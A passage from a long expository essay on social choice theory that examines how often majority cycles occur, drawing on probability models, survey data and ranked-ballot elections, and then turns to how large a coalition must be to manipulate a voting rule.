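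On this view, the cycles among 1,001 voters with a five percent tilt are sampling errors, because the population has the ranking abc and a larger sample would reveal it. That is a good answer if the 1,001 are survey respondents, but not if they are all the members of a club that has to choose a president, because then the club's own majority preferences form a cycle.

### Voters who influence one another

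All of these results assume that voters choose independently. Koehler and Mossel study a model, first proposed by the physicists Raffaelli and Marsili, in which no alternative has an advantage but voters tend to agree. Taken alone, each voter is equally likely to have any of the six rankings. The probability of a whole profile, however, is proportional to

exp(−(β/n) D),

where D counts the disagreements. It adds up, over every ordered pair of voters, the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rank differently. The parameter β measures the strength of the influence, and β = 0 is impartial culture.

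For three alternatives, Koehler and Mossel prove that the probability of a Condorcet winner in a large electorate is (3/2π) arccos(3/(4β − 9)) when β is below 3/4. The table gives the corresponding probability of a cycle. The middle column shows, for each β, the chance that a voter shares the others' ranking if they all agree.

| β | Chance of joining a unanimous group | Chance of a majority cycle |
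|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 0.9% |
| above 0.75 | above 64% | tends to 0 |

The fraction 3/(4β − 9) is the correlation between any two of the margins for "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". It is −1/3 under impartial culture and falls to −1/2 as β approaches 3/4. At −1/2, the sum of the margins is negligible compared with the margins, so the three margins cannot all be positive or all be negative. Influence makes the margins larger, but their sum stays small because each voter's ranking is consistent.

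The value β = 3/4 is a critical point, comparable to the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Below it, an event is very rare among these voters if and only if it is very rare among independent voters. Koehler and Mossel use this equivalence to extend Mossel's quantitative Arrow theorem to every β below 3/4. Above 3/4, the probability that majority voting produces a cycle is exponentially small in n.

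With k alternatives, they prove the Arrow result for β below 1/(k − 1) and show that the transition has happened by β = 3/(k + 1), which they conjecture is the exact boundary.

Influence between voters makes cycles rare only if it reaches across the whole electorate. Koehler and Mossel also consider voters who come in pairs, such as couples, and influence only their partners. The probability of a cycle then falls to about 7.1 percent at a β of roughly 0.5 and rises again as the influence gets stronger. Partners who always agree act as one voter, so the electorate is half as large but just as random, and the probability returns to 8.8 percent. This version has no critical point, and the quantitative Arrow theorem holds for every β. Tightly knit groups that ignore one another therefore do not protect against cycles. The model with electorate-wide influence does not determine which side of the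 critical point a real electorate is on.

### Noise added to the worst case

Computer scientists had met a similar gap between theory and practice with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as scheduling. It is extremely slow on some contrived inputs but fast on ordinary ones. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by proving that small random changes to an input make it easy. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia 2020) applied this method, known as smoothed analysis, to voting. In its model, an adversary who wants a cycle picks a probability distribution over rankings for each voter from a given set of distributions. Each voter's ballot is then drawn independently.

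Xia's theorem concerns the populations that the adversary could create by mixing distributions from the set in any proportions. If none of these has a majority cycle, even when ties count as wins for either side, the probability of a cycle shrinks exponentially as voters are added. If one of them does, there are arbitrarily large electorates in which the adversary can keep the probability above a fixed level. The theorem assumes a fixed number of alternatives and a minimum probability for every ranking.

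Few natural sets meet the first condition. Any set that treats the alternatives alike fails it, since mixing its distributions in the right proportions gives the uniform distribution, which is tied on every pair. One example is the Mallows model when voters can be assigned any central ranking. In this model, a ranking's probability falls by a constant factor φ for each pair it reverses relative to the central one. Noisy versions of Black's four single-peaked rankings also fail, because the adversary can assign abc to half the voters and cba to the rest. Xia's conclusion that the paradox "may not be a big concern in practice" therefore holds only where the possible voters lean towards a common ranking.

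Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) are more explicit about the limits in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*. In their version, the adversary picks a complete profile and each ballot then changes slightly at random. They show that existing majority cycles survive small amounts of noise with high probability.

In the earlier electorate with 40 percent for abc, 35 for bca and 25 for cab, majorities of 65, 75 and 60 percent form a cycle. Replacing half of the ballots with random ones lowers the expected majorities to 57.5, 62.5 and 55 percent. With 10,000 voters, the smallest margin is about 1,000 votes, ten times its standard deviation. Random ballots shrink all expected margins in the same proportion, so they cannot turn an expected cycle into a ranking or a ranking into a cycle.

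Noise does remove failures that depend on near-ties. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, for all the common rules they study, the chance that a small group of voters could change the winner tends to zero as the number of voters n grows, provided the group is much smaller than √n. The failures described by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore become rare in large electorates, but cycles do not necessarily become rare.

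How fast they fade depends on the voting rule. In the Mallows model with six alternatives, when φ is halved from 1/5 to 1/10, plurality and the Borda count need about twice as many voters for the same protection. The veto rule, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places, needs at least 16 times as many. If every voter's top two are a and b, slight noise rarely moves either to last place, so they stay tied under veto.

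Flanigan and colleagues also find that Arrow's impossibility no longer holds under noise, but only because of how Arrow defines a dictator. A rule that follows voter 1 on every profile except one has no dictator in his sense, and noise makes the exceptional profile very unlikely. They propose a stricter condition, under which no voter may control the outcome even in the immediate neighbourhood of a profile, and leave open whether the impossibility would hold under noise with that condition.

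### The objection from several dimensions

The critical weakness of Tullock's map is its assumption that voters are evenly spread around a centre. Barbaro and Kurella recount two results about what happens without it. In 1967, Charles Plott showed that with two or more dimensions a Condorcet winner exists only under a very strict form of symmetry. If more than half of the voters have their favourite points on one side of a line through a proposal, a small move towards that side brings the proposal nearer to all of those voters, and the new proposal beats the old one. An unbeatable proposal must therefore have at most half of the voters on either side of every line through it. When three voters are at the corners of a triangle, no such point exists. In larger electorates, the symmetry usually requires voters to be paired off in exactly opposite directions around the winning point, and moving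 a single voter can destroy the symmetry.

In 1979, Richard McKelvey showed that, without this symmetry, cycles can extend over the entire set of options. Whoever decides the order of votes could then have great power. Suppose three people divide $100 by majority vote, and each cares only about her own share. The first person controls the agenda and starts from an almost equal division:

| Proposal | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Supporters against the previous proposal |
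|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1 and 3 |
| Third | 99 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and person 1 ends up with $99. Persons 2 and 3 prefer to go back to the start, which completes the cycle. Tullock himself writes in a later essay, *Problems of Voting*, that Condorcet discovered "a serious paradox" in the usual procedure of voting on amendments one after another.

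The size of the electorate is not a sufficient reply, because replacing each person with a bloc of a million people changes nothing. It matters that the blocs have directly opposed interests and that nobody stands between them. In an electorate spread fairly evenly around a centre, one majority vote can move the outcome outwards by no more than 2r. With a million voters, an agenda setter would need more than a hundred successive votes to move it by one standard deviation. The voters would also have to be short-sighted, because Person 2 gains from the first proposal only if no further votes follow. If she expects more votes, she does better to reject it.

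A general election also differs from a committee that can amend a proposal without limit, because voters choose among a handful of parties or candidates and only cycles among those matter. Barbaro and Kurella argue that a few lines of political conflict, or even one, probably shape preferences over parties. Voters' rankings could then be orderly enough to prevent most cycles without being strictly single-peaked. Plott's and McKelvey's theorems imply that some possible set of proposals is cyclic, but cycles could still be rare among the proposals that people actually vote on.

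### The objection from political strategy

William Riker, an American political scientist, doubted that the alternatives put to a vote are selected neutrally. He argued that losing politicians have good reason to raise a new issue that divides the winning side. In the example with blocs of 40, 35 and 25 percent, if the original choice is between a and b, the first and third blocs prefer a, which wins with 65 percent. The leader of the losing bloc then proposes c, which appeals to the third bloc. If the first vote is between a and c, c wins with 60 percent, and b then beats c with 75 percent. The bloc that supported b wins even though no voter has changed their preference between a and b.

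The probability models don't account for this objection because they take the alternatives as given. Suppose each new issue has a 1 percent chance of creating a cycle that a politician can use, and the chances are independent. A politician who can choose among a hundred such issues then has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works. Riker concluded in 1982 that Arrow's theorem and related results undermine the idea of a popular will. *The General Will and Social Choice Theory* (1992) accepts that these results are relevant but calls such conclusions premature.

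One reply is that useful issues may be much scarcer than this, because the new alternative has to beat the current winner and lose to the current loser. It cannot do both if it lies on the same line as the old ones and voters' preferences remain single-peaked. The politician needs an issue on which opinions cut across the old division in the right proportions, and opponents can look for their own issues or change their position on the new one.

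Some theorists also dispute that such cycles are harmful. Barbaro and Kurella cite Miller's argument that cycles protect minorities, since a group that loses one vote can hope to be part of a later majority.

Historical examples have not settled how often the strategy succeeds. List notes that the political theorist Gerry Mackie has challenged several famous claims to have found cycles. If politicians regularly created cycles, however, election surveys should contain them, and researchers have looked for them in hundreds of elections.

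## What ballots and surveys show about cycles

If voters ranked seven parties at random, a large electorate would have no Condorcet winner in 37 percent of elections. Researchers find that about 1 percent of real elections with thousands of voters or more have no Condorcet winner. Small groups lack one more often, and roughly a quarter of online polls have none.

### Ratings from 253 elections

Few countries ask voters to rank the parties, so researchers have to infer rankings from other data. Barbaro and Kurella used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, in which national research teams ask representative samples the same questions after an election. Respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. The data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with about 1,700 respondents per election.

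A respondent who gives party A two points, party B four and party C one ranks them B, A, C. If she gives two parties the same rating, she counts for neither side in that comparison. A party she did not rate goes to the bottom of her ranking. Barbaro and Kurella then count how many respondents prefer each party in every pair, and look for a party that wins all its comparisons.

A cycle left no Condorcet winner in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. Four other elections had a cycle among parties or candidates who all lost to a Condorcet winner. Of the 8,099 triples of parties or candidates, five (0.06 percent) were cyclic. About 710 would have been cyclic if each election had had a large electorate with random preferences.

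A different sample of survey respondents might have given a different result. To measure this uncertainty, Barbaro and Kurella used the bootstrap. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples of the original size at random from the original respondents, so that some respondents appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, no sample had a cycle.

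Their article singles out two parliamentary elections with a noteworthy share of cyclic samples, Peru in 2011 (18 percent) and Iceland in 2003 (11 percent). *Electronic supplementary material to 'On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox'* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) lists seven more elections with shares between 3 and 9 percent, including Hong Kong in 2012 and Latvia in 2018. These shares are still small, but they show that the absence of a cycle was less certain in some countries than in others.

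The one cycle, in Peru, depended on the make-up of the sample. For some elections, the survey teams supply weights that correct for under-represented groups of voters. About 26 percent of the unweighted samples for the Peruvian presidential election were cyclic, but none of the weighted samples were, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 percent of those. But for Croatia in 2007, weighting raised the share of cyclic samples from 1.2 to 11.4 percent.

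### Three Dutch parties

A few votes can reverse a narrow majority, but the result is often a different ranking rather than a cycle. In the German survey of 2013, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the reverse. The Social Democrats won that comparison in about a quarter of the bootstrap samples, but none of the samples had a cycle, because the Greens were too far behind to beat whichever party came first.

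The closest three-way contest in the data was between the conservative VVD, the centrist D66 and the left-wing GroenLinks in the 2017 Dutch election. The sample had 938 respondents, many of whom rated two of the parties equally.

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VVD against GroenLinks | 376 | 368 | 8 |
| D66 against VVD | 342 | 327 | 15 |
| D66 against GroenLinks | 309 | 274 | 35 |

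D66 is the Condorcet winner. The two narrowest majorities would both have to reverse to produce one of the two possible cycles, in which GroenLinks beats the VVD, the VVD beats D66 and D66 beats GroenLinks. The VVD would have to lose ground to GroenLinks while gaining ground on D66, which is hard because most respondents rank the VVD either above both rivals or below both. Only the 50 respondents with the ranking GroenLinks, VVD, D66, about 5 percent of the sample, push both margins in the required direction.

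The smallest number of new respondents that could reverse both majorities is 16, and all 16 would need to have this one ranking. Barbaro and Kurella put the probability of that at practically zero.

This argument explains why a cycle is unlikely but overstates how unlikely it is. A bootstrap sample redraws all 938 respondents, so the two margins typically move by more than 25 votes. By the normal approximation, GroenLinks overtakes the VVD in 38 percent of samples and the VVD overtakes D66 in 28 percent. Both happen in about 3 percent, rather than the 11 percent expected if they were independent, because the VVD's two margins have a correlation of 0.6. In some of those samples D66 also falls behind GroenLinks, so there is no cycle. Including the other possible cycle, which needs only GroenLinks to overtake D66, a cycle occurs in between 2 and 3 percent of samples.

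The supplement gives 0.01 percent, or one sample in 10,000, which is hard to reconcile with its own counts for each ranking. Both figures are low for an election in which all three margins were below 4 percent of the sample.

### Several dimensions without cycles

About 80 percent of the Dutch respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties, and fewer than 20 percent put D66, the middle party, last. Barbaro and Kurella argue that this pattern is general. In 1.8 million ratings, they found that respondents give lower ratings to parties further from them on a left–right scale. Distance alone accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings.

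But a single dimension does not describe most electorates. Barbaro and Kurella also used factor analysis to estimate how few underlying dimensions can explain a set of ratings. Three dimensions were enough in 49 percent of the elections and two in another 34 percent. With two or more dimensions, the guarantee from single-peaked preferences no longer applies, and Plott's and McKelvey's theorems imply that cycles are possible. Cycles hardly ever occurred among the parties people could actually vote for, which is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection based on multiple dimensions.

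Barbaro and Kurella also tested whether the ranks that respondents gave each party could have come from uniformly random rankings, and rejected this for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. The result counts against impartial culture as a description of voters, but it doesn't explain why cycles are so rare, because List showed that some small departures from uniformity make cycles almost certain. The low share of voters who put the middle party last is more informative, because it shows that the departure favours a majority ranking over a cycle.

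### Ballots that voters cast

Survey respondents have nothing at stake, so ballots from ranked-voting elections are a useful check on surveys. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) count the elections with a Condorcet winner in four collections of ballots, three of them political. Of 538 American elections held between 1998 and 2024, including 28 for officers of the American Psychological Association, two had no Condorcet winner. Of 1,070 Scottish council elections, 14 had none, and two of those appear to be ties. All 328 Australian elections had one. Across the three collections, 16 of 1,936 elections (0.8 percent) had no Condorcet winner.

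The two American cases are a city council election in Minneapolis in 2021 and a school board election in Oakland in 2022:

| Election | Majorities, in votes |
|---|---|
| Minneapolis, Ward 2 | Arab beats Gordon by 225, Gordon beats Worlobah by 73, Worlobah beats Arab by 15 |
| Oakland, District 4 | Resnick beats Manigo by 557, Manigo beats Hutchinson by 46, Hutchinson beats Resnick by 299 |

Among these American ballots, Minneapolis was the only case until the Oakland election a year later. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 elections for political office in which nobody had a majority of first places. Leaving out elections with such a majority makes the test stricter, because a majority candidate beats everybody else and rules out a cycle at the top. They report that an earlier study of 147 of these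 elections found only one without a Condorcet winner. Their Oakland data end in 2020, so they don't include the Oakland cycle.

All of these majorities were narrow compared with the electorate. About 10,000 people voted in the Minneapolis ward, and if eight of Worlobah's supporters had ranked Arab above her, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. The cycle is therefore weak evidence that the ward's wider population had cyclic majority preferences. The election still needed a winner, and instant runoff elected Worlobah, although a majority of those who expressed a preference between her and Gordon ranked Gordon higher.

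In 2022, the ballots in Aberdeenshire's West Garioch ward contained a cycle among three candidates, Grant, Smith and Payne. Each of them beat all five other candidates head to head, but each lost to one of the other two, by margins of 9, 14 and 70 votes. The cycle did not affect who was elected, because the ward had three seats and these three candidates won them.

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy conducted the largest recent study of ranked elections, analysing about 4,000 in 2024–25, including some 2,000 political ones. In its summary, the institute reports that instant runoff and Condorcet methods nearly always elected the same candidate, but it gives no count of cycles. Todd and Volić's count is the closest available substitute, since Volić directs the institute (McCormick, 2025, *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*). The two collections probably overlap a good deal.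 The study's data site, Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, lists 567 American, 327 Australian and 1,128 Scottish elections, close to the numbers Todd and Volić used.

The institute also simulated millions of elections from American survey data. In one such simulation, *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in more than 99 percent of elections, even when many voters ranked only some of the candidates. But the model places voters and candidates on a single left–right line, where complete and accurate ballots could never form a cycle. The result therefore shows that incomplete ballots rarely prevent a Condorcet winner in this model, but it is not independent evidence that cycles are rare among real voters.

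### The numbers of voters and alternatives

Todd and Volić's fourth collection consists of 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website that clubs, offices and groups of friends use to make decisions. Only 73.6 percent of these polls had a Condorcet winner.

| Data | Number | Average alternatives | Average voters | No Condorcet winner | Impartial culture, many voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
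| US ballots | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Australian ballots | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0% | 32% |
| Scottish ballots | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 1.3% | 37% |
| National surveys | 253 | 6 to 7 | about 1,700 | 0.4%, or 1.2% with ties | about a third |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 26.4% | 45% |

The averages for the online polls cover only polls with a Condorcet winner. The higher figure for the surveys includes Hong Kong in 2012 and Slovenia in 1996, for which the supplement lists two joint winners.

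The polls have more alternatives and far fewer voters than the elections, and both differences matter in the theory. Ties are also more common in small groups. If ten people are each equally likely to prefer either alternative in a pair, that pair ties about a quarter of the time. Todd and Volić do not separate ties from cycles, so the share of polls with a true cycle is lower than 26.4 percent by an unknown amount.

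Andrew Myers, the computer scientist who created the website, found a Condorcet winner in 83 percent of polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8 percent of those with at least 300. By contrast, impartial culture predicts that nearly half of large polls with nine alternatives should have no winner.

One would expect this pattern if most groups have a consistent collective preference that a small sample of their members can obscure, as in the earlier example of a five percent tilt. Polls with many voters may also differ in other ways, such as offering fewer alternatives or including a well-known favourite. A fair test would compare polls of different sizes with the same number of alternatives.

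The number of alternatives seems to matter less in these data than in the random model. Scottish ballots with seven candidates have a Condorcet winner almost as often as American ones with five, although the random model predicts a difference of 12 percentage points. These data can hardly establish a general rule, because elections rarely have more than ten serious candidates and none of the collections covers a few people ranking dozens of alternatives.

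### Elections that may have had cycles

Barbaro and Kurella report that the political scientist Adrian van Deemen, in a 2014 review, found the practical importance of the paradox far from settled, mainly because reliable data were scarce. Before the recent studies, national parliamentary elections had been studied in only three countries, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark. Much of the other evidence came from simulations or from elections in universities and professional associations.

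Barbaro and Kurella name two national elections in this literature that probably had a cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard identified the Danish case in a study of eight Danish elections. Richard Potthoff and Michael Munger concluded that in 2016 Donald Trump was apparently the Condorcet loser, the candidate who loses to every other head-to-head, and doubted that Hillary Clinton was the Condorcet winner.

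Neither election is in Barbaro and Kurella's data. The surveys they use begin in 1996, and they had to leave out most American presidential elections because respondents had rated only two candidates. Their count of one cycle in 253 elections therefore excludes the two cases with the best previous evidence. Adding both would raise the rate to 3 in 255, or 1.2 percent, but that would overstate the frequency, since these elections drew researchers' attention because they may have had cycles.

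A study by Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections does not contradict these results, although it found no strict Condorcet winner in the great majority of elections. Every election had at least one weak Condorcet winner, a party that no other party beats.

When many people have no preference, the result can depend heavily on how a majority is defined. In the Dutch sample, 342 respondents preferred D66 to the VVD and 327 preferred the VVD, which Barbaro and Kurella count as a win for D66. But if a party needs the support of more than half of all 938 respondents to beat another, none of the three parties beats any other and all three are weak winners. A stricter definition of a majority turns many narrow victories into ties. It also makes cycles harder to form, because each majority in a cycle has to be larger.

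Condorcet's method needs a tie-breaking rule when there is no strict winner. This is a milder problem than a cycle, because the group can choose a weak winner without any majority preferring another option.

### What the data leave out

Most of the studies share some limitations, and these don't all favour the same side.

In a sample of 1,700 people with a preference, one party's lead over another has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. The leads in the Minneapolis cycle were between 0.2 and 2.3 points. A survey of 1,700 people drawn from a large electorate with those leads would usually find a ranking instead of a cycle. It could also find a cycle in a closely divided electorate that has a ranking. Surveys can therefore rule out cycles with wide margins but reveal little about narrow ones. Evidence on those has to come from ballots, which record the whole electorate.

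**Sample size.** One cycle in 253 elections is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 2 percent, even if the elections were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the same countries appear several times, with many of the same parties.

**Missing parties.** A survey that covers at most nine parties omits the smaller ones, and more alternatives mean more chances of a cycle. A small party can even be the Condorcet winner, as D66 was in 2017 with only 12 percent of the vote. Respondents also leave out parties they don't know, and placing these last creates some agreement about which parties are at the bottom. Barbaro and Kurella instead gave unrated parties the median rating from other respondents, and the number of cycles barely changed.

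**Equal ratings.** Of the 938 Dutch respondents, only 406 had a strict ranking of the three parties. Another 389 rated two of them equally, and 143 rated all three equally. Someone who gives two parties seven points each may still have a slight preference that an 11-point scale cannot capture. To test the effect of these ties, Barbaro and Kurella broke them by adding a small random number to every rating. In the Icelandic election of 2003, where equal ratings were common, this reduced the share of cyclic samples from 11 to 2 percent. In most elections the result hardly changed.

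**Incomplete ballots.** In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, 30 percent of voters ranked only one of the three main candidates. Minneapolis lets voters rank only three candidates, and five stood in Ward 2. Analysts usually treat unranked candidates as tied for last place, so a voter who ranked neither Arab nor Worlobah had no effect on the comparison between them. That comparison was decided by 15 votes, so complete ballots could easily have removed the cycle. They could also have created cycles in other close elections that appear to have a Condorcet winner.

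**Insincere ballots.** Voters may also misreport their preferences, which could hide a cycle or create one. This is less of a problem with survey ratings, since respondents gain nothing by misreporting. But respondents give the ratings after the election, when some may like the winner more than they did before, which could make a Condorcet winner look more secure than it was beforehand.

Parties and primaries select candidates before any voter sees a ballot, and people who expect to lose often don't run. The data therefore measure how often cycles occur among the alternatives that remain. The scarcity of cycles among parties counts against Riker's argument about losing politicians, but the data don't cover cycles among policies that never became a party's programme or among amendments in a parliament. A low rate of cycles in general elections therefore doesn't show how often legislatures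 face them.

### Borda and Condorcet winners

The rarity of cycles also affects the choice between voting rules. The Borda count can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, but this is uncommon. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, 93.4 percent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners.

The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner are usually the same candidate because both depend on the same pairwise majorities. If the unranked candidates on a ballot share the remaining points equally, a candidate's Borda score rises by half a point for each vote added to her total margin over all rivals. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every rival, so her total is positive. She can lose the Borda count only to someone who beats the other candidates by much larger margins.

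Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60 percent of voters have the ranking abc and 40 percent have bca. The Condorcet winner is a, which beats both b and c by 20 points, for a total of 40. But b wins the Borda count with a total of 80, because it loses to a by 20 points and beats c by 100. Without c, a would have won the Borda count. In the surveys, the Condorcet and Borda winners were the same party in 98 percent of cases when the Condorcet winner was social democratic or liberal, but in only 85 percent when it was conservative or Christian democratic.

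Actual elections picked the Condorcet winner less often. The Condorcet winner became the largest party in 61 percent of parliamentary elections under proportional representation and 68 percent under plurality rules, and won 79 percent of presidential elections. The survey data imply that Vicente Fox, who won Mexico's 2000 presidential election, would have lost to every other candidate in a two-way contest. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to existing systems, because the Borda results come from the same survey answers as the Condorcet winners, while the election results come from separate votes, some of them tactical.

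The ballots cast in Alaska's 2022 election show that Nick Begich would have beaten both Sarah Palin and Mary Peltola head to head, but he had the fewest first places and instant runoff eliminated him. Peltola won, as she would have under plurality. Begich would have won the Borda count with about 189,000 points to Peltola's 171,000 and Palin's 150,000, based on the ballot counts that Graham-Squire and McCune publish and giving no points to unranked candidates. An election can therefore have a Condorcet winner who loses, and this seems to happen more often than cycles do.

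When a cycle occurs, the Borda count still produces a winner, though the winner may win only narrowly. With unranked candidates sharing points, Arab would have won comfortably in Minneapolis. In Oakland, the total margins were 258 for Resnick and 253 for Hutchinson, so Resnick would have won by two and a half Borda points.

### What would settle the question

There is strong evidence that cycles are rare in large electorates choosing among a few parties or candidates. Surveys and cast ballots have different weaknesses, but the estimated frequency of cycles is near or below 1 percent in both. More data of the same kind would mainly refine the estimate. Confirming a lead of one percentage point with reasonable confidence takes about 40,000 respondents, more than 20 times the average sample in Barbaro and Kurella's data.

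The remaining disagreement is about other settings. To test Riker's argument, researchers would need people's rankings of policies and possible candidates before parties and primaries narrowed the field. They could then compare cycles among all these options with cycles among those that reached the ballot. For committees and legislatures, they would need members' complete rankings of all the proposals and amendments, because successive yes-or-no votes usually leave some pairs uncompared.

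For small groups, the online polls may already contain much of the necessary information. Researchers could sort the polls by the numbers of voters and alternatives, and report ties separately from cycles. They could also check how often a cycle disappears when more members of the same group vote. If it usually does, the cycle was mostly an accident of who took part and a larger sample would solve the problem, but if it persists, the group itself has cyclic preferences.

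## How often voters can gain by misreporting, and whether they do

Ballots can reveal a majority cycle, but a misreported ballot looks exactly like a sincere one. Researchers therefore seldom count manipulations. They estimate how often one was possible, and the answer depends on whether voters act alone or together. It helps to keep three rates apart:

- The single-voter rate is the share of profiles that are manipulable in the sense used so far, by one voter acting alone.
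- The coalition rate is the share of profiles in which a group of voters could change their ballots together and get a winner whom they all prefer.
- The actual rate is the share of voters who do misreport.

The individual and coalition rates can differ greatly, as they do in the earlier electorate with a five percent tilt towards abc. Suppose 10,000 such voters use plurality. On average a gets 3,667 first places, and b and c get 3,167 each. The lead of 500 votes has a standard deviation of about 82, so the chance that a single ballot changes the result is less than one in a billion. But about 1,580 of c's supporters prefer b to a, and if a third of them vote for b, b wins. The coalition rate is therefore close to 100 percent. The same tilt makes cycles almost impossible in an electorate of this size, so a tilt that protects majority voting from cycles may not protect plurality from coalitions.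 The model does not predict how many of c's supporters would really switch.

### How large a coalition has to be

In that example a has a real advantage. Under impartial culture no alternative has one, and the winner's lead is a much smaller accident of sampling. With 10,000 voters, three alternatives and plurality, it averages 49 votes. About 1,700 voters rank the last-placed alternative first and the runner-up second, and each of them who switches to the runner-up closes the gap by one vote. The normal approximation gives the chance that a coalition of these voters is large enough:

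| Voters who switch | Chance that they change the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 200 | over 99% |

The coalition size typically needed to change the result grows with √n, where n is the number of voters, so it is around 100 in an election with 10,000 voters. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved that under most rules that award points by position, such as plurality and the Borda count, a coalition much smaller than √n almost never has the power to change the result, and a much larger one almost always does. According to *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended this to a wide range of other rules, including instant runoff. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012), Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz proved that for almost all common rules, the probability that a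 coalition of c√n voters can change the result rises smoothly with c.

Their argument for large coalitions covers every rule that treats voters alike. Suppose b wins in at least some fixed share of random profiles. For any profile, count the fewest ballots that must change to make b win. Changing one ballot alters this count by at most one, and the n ballots are independent, so the count rarely differs from its average by more than a few multiples of √n. Since the count is zero in that fixed share of profiles, its average must be at most of order √n. In almost every profile, changing a few multiples of √n ballots is therefore enough to make b win.

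The ballots that need changing may belong to people outside the coalition. But if the outcome depends only on how many voters submit each ranking, a somewhat larger coalition contains enough voters with each ranking to make the changes itself.

The explicit constant in this proof is too large to be useful for an electorate of 10,000. With three alternatives under impartial culture, a guaranteed 90 percent chance requires about 386√n voters, which is 38,600 when n is 10,000. The guarantee is useful only for electorates of more than about 149,000. The table and direct calculation for plurality both show that far fewer than 386√n voters are enough.

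These theorems also assume that a coalition is picked in advance and that its members will cast any ballot, whatever they prefer, which gives them more freedom than self-interested voters have. A hundred voters picked at random could change the plurality winner in about 89 percent of profiles, and could elect any of the three alternatives in about 56 percent. Only about 17 of the hundred would have the ranking that makes switching to the runner-up worthwhile. If only those 17 switch, the winner changes in about 23 percent of profiles.

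Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, cites a later result by Xia that, under impartial culture and many standard rules, the chance that B voters can manipulate is of order B/√n until it approaches one. This agrees with the top of the table.

All of this assumes that voters choose independently from the same distribution and that every alternative has a fixed chance of winning, however large the electorate. The second assumption fails in the tilted electorate, where a's lead grows in proportion to n. A coalition must then be a fixed share of the electorate, about 500 people out of 10,000 or 50,000 out of a million. In most public elections the leader is ahead by some percentage of the vote, so the need to organise a large coalition protects them more than the √n threshold suggests.

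### Manipulation that is hard to compute

A coalition also has to work out which ballots to cast. This is trivial under plurality but can be difficult under instant runoff, because changing one ballot may alter the order in which the rule eliminates alternatives. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed this difficulty as a defence against manipulation, since voters cannot misreport to their advantage if they cannot work out how.

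The formal version of the defence relies on NP-hardness. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for all its cases would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) recounts that Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that manipulating the single transferable vote, which is instant runoff when there is one post to fill, is NP-hard. In 2009 it was still one of the few common rules for which this had been proved when votes have equal weight and the manipulator knows all the other ballots.

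The proof assumes that the number of alternatives grows without limit. With five alternatives there are only 120 possible ballots, and a voter who knows how everyone else has voted can try them all. The defence therefore does not stop a single manipulator in most elections.

The more general reply to the defence based on computational hardness is that NP-hardness describes the worst case. Walsh (2011), in *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?*, points out that manipulation may often be easy in practice. If a method found the right ballots in all but one profile in a million, the hardness proof would still hold, but the hardness would protect almost nobody. Under the independent models, the √n results make the question even easier, since the size of a coalition is usually enough to tell whether it can succeed. The quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also challenged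 this defence, by considering the chance that a random misreport succeeds.

Hard cases could still cluster among coalitions of about √n voters. In many computational problems, the hardest instances occur where a solution abruptly goes from nearly always possible to nearly always impossible. Mossel and colleagues think the smooth change they found suggests that manipulation is not hard there either, though they do not prove it. Walsh had found the same smoothness in experiments with veto and the single transferable vote, some using votes from real elections.

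Mossel and colleagues mention that easy computation also helps officials plan audits of voting machines. They can find the smallest number of ballots that would change a result, and so learn how large an error would have to be to matter.

### One profile under five rules

Rules differ more in how many people a manipulation needs than in how hard it is to compute. Suppose 100 voters have these rankings, and ties go to the alphabetically first alternative:

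| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| abc | 40 |
| bac | 35 |
| cab | 13 |
| cba | 12 |

If everyone votes sincerely, a wins under all five rules in the next table. The 47 voters who prefer b to a would like to change that result. One of these rules, minimax, elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

| Rule | What b's side can do | Voters able to help | Voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
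| Veto | Put a last instead of c | 35 | 2 |
| Plurality | Vote for b instead of c | 12 | 6 |
| Borda count | Put a last, or b first | 47 | 7 |
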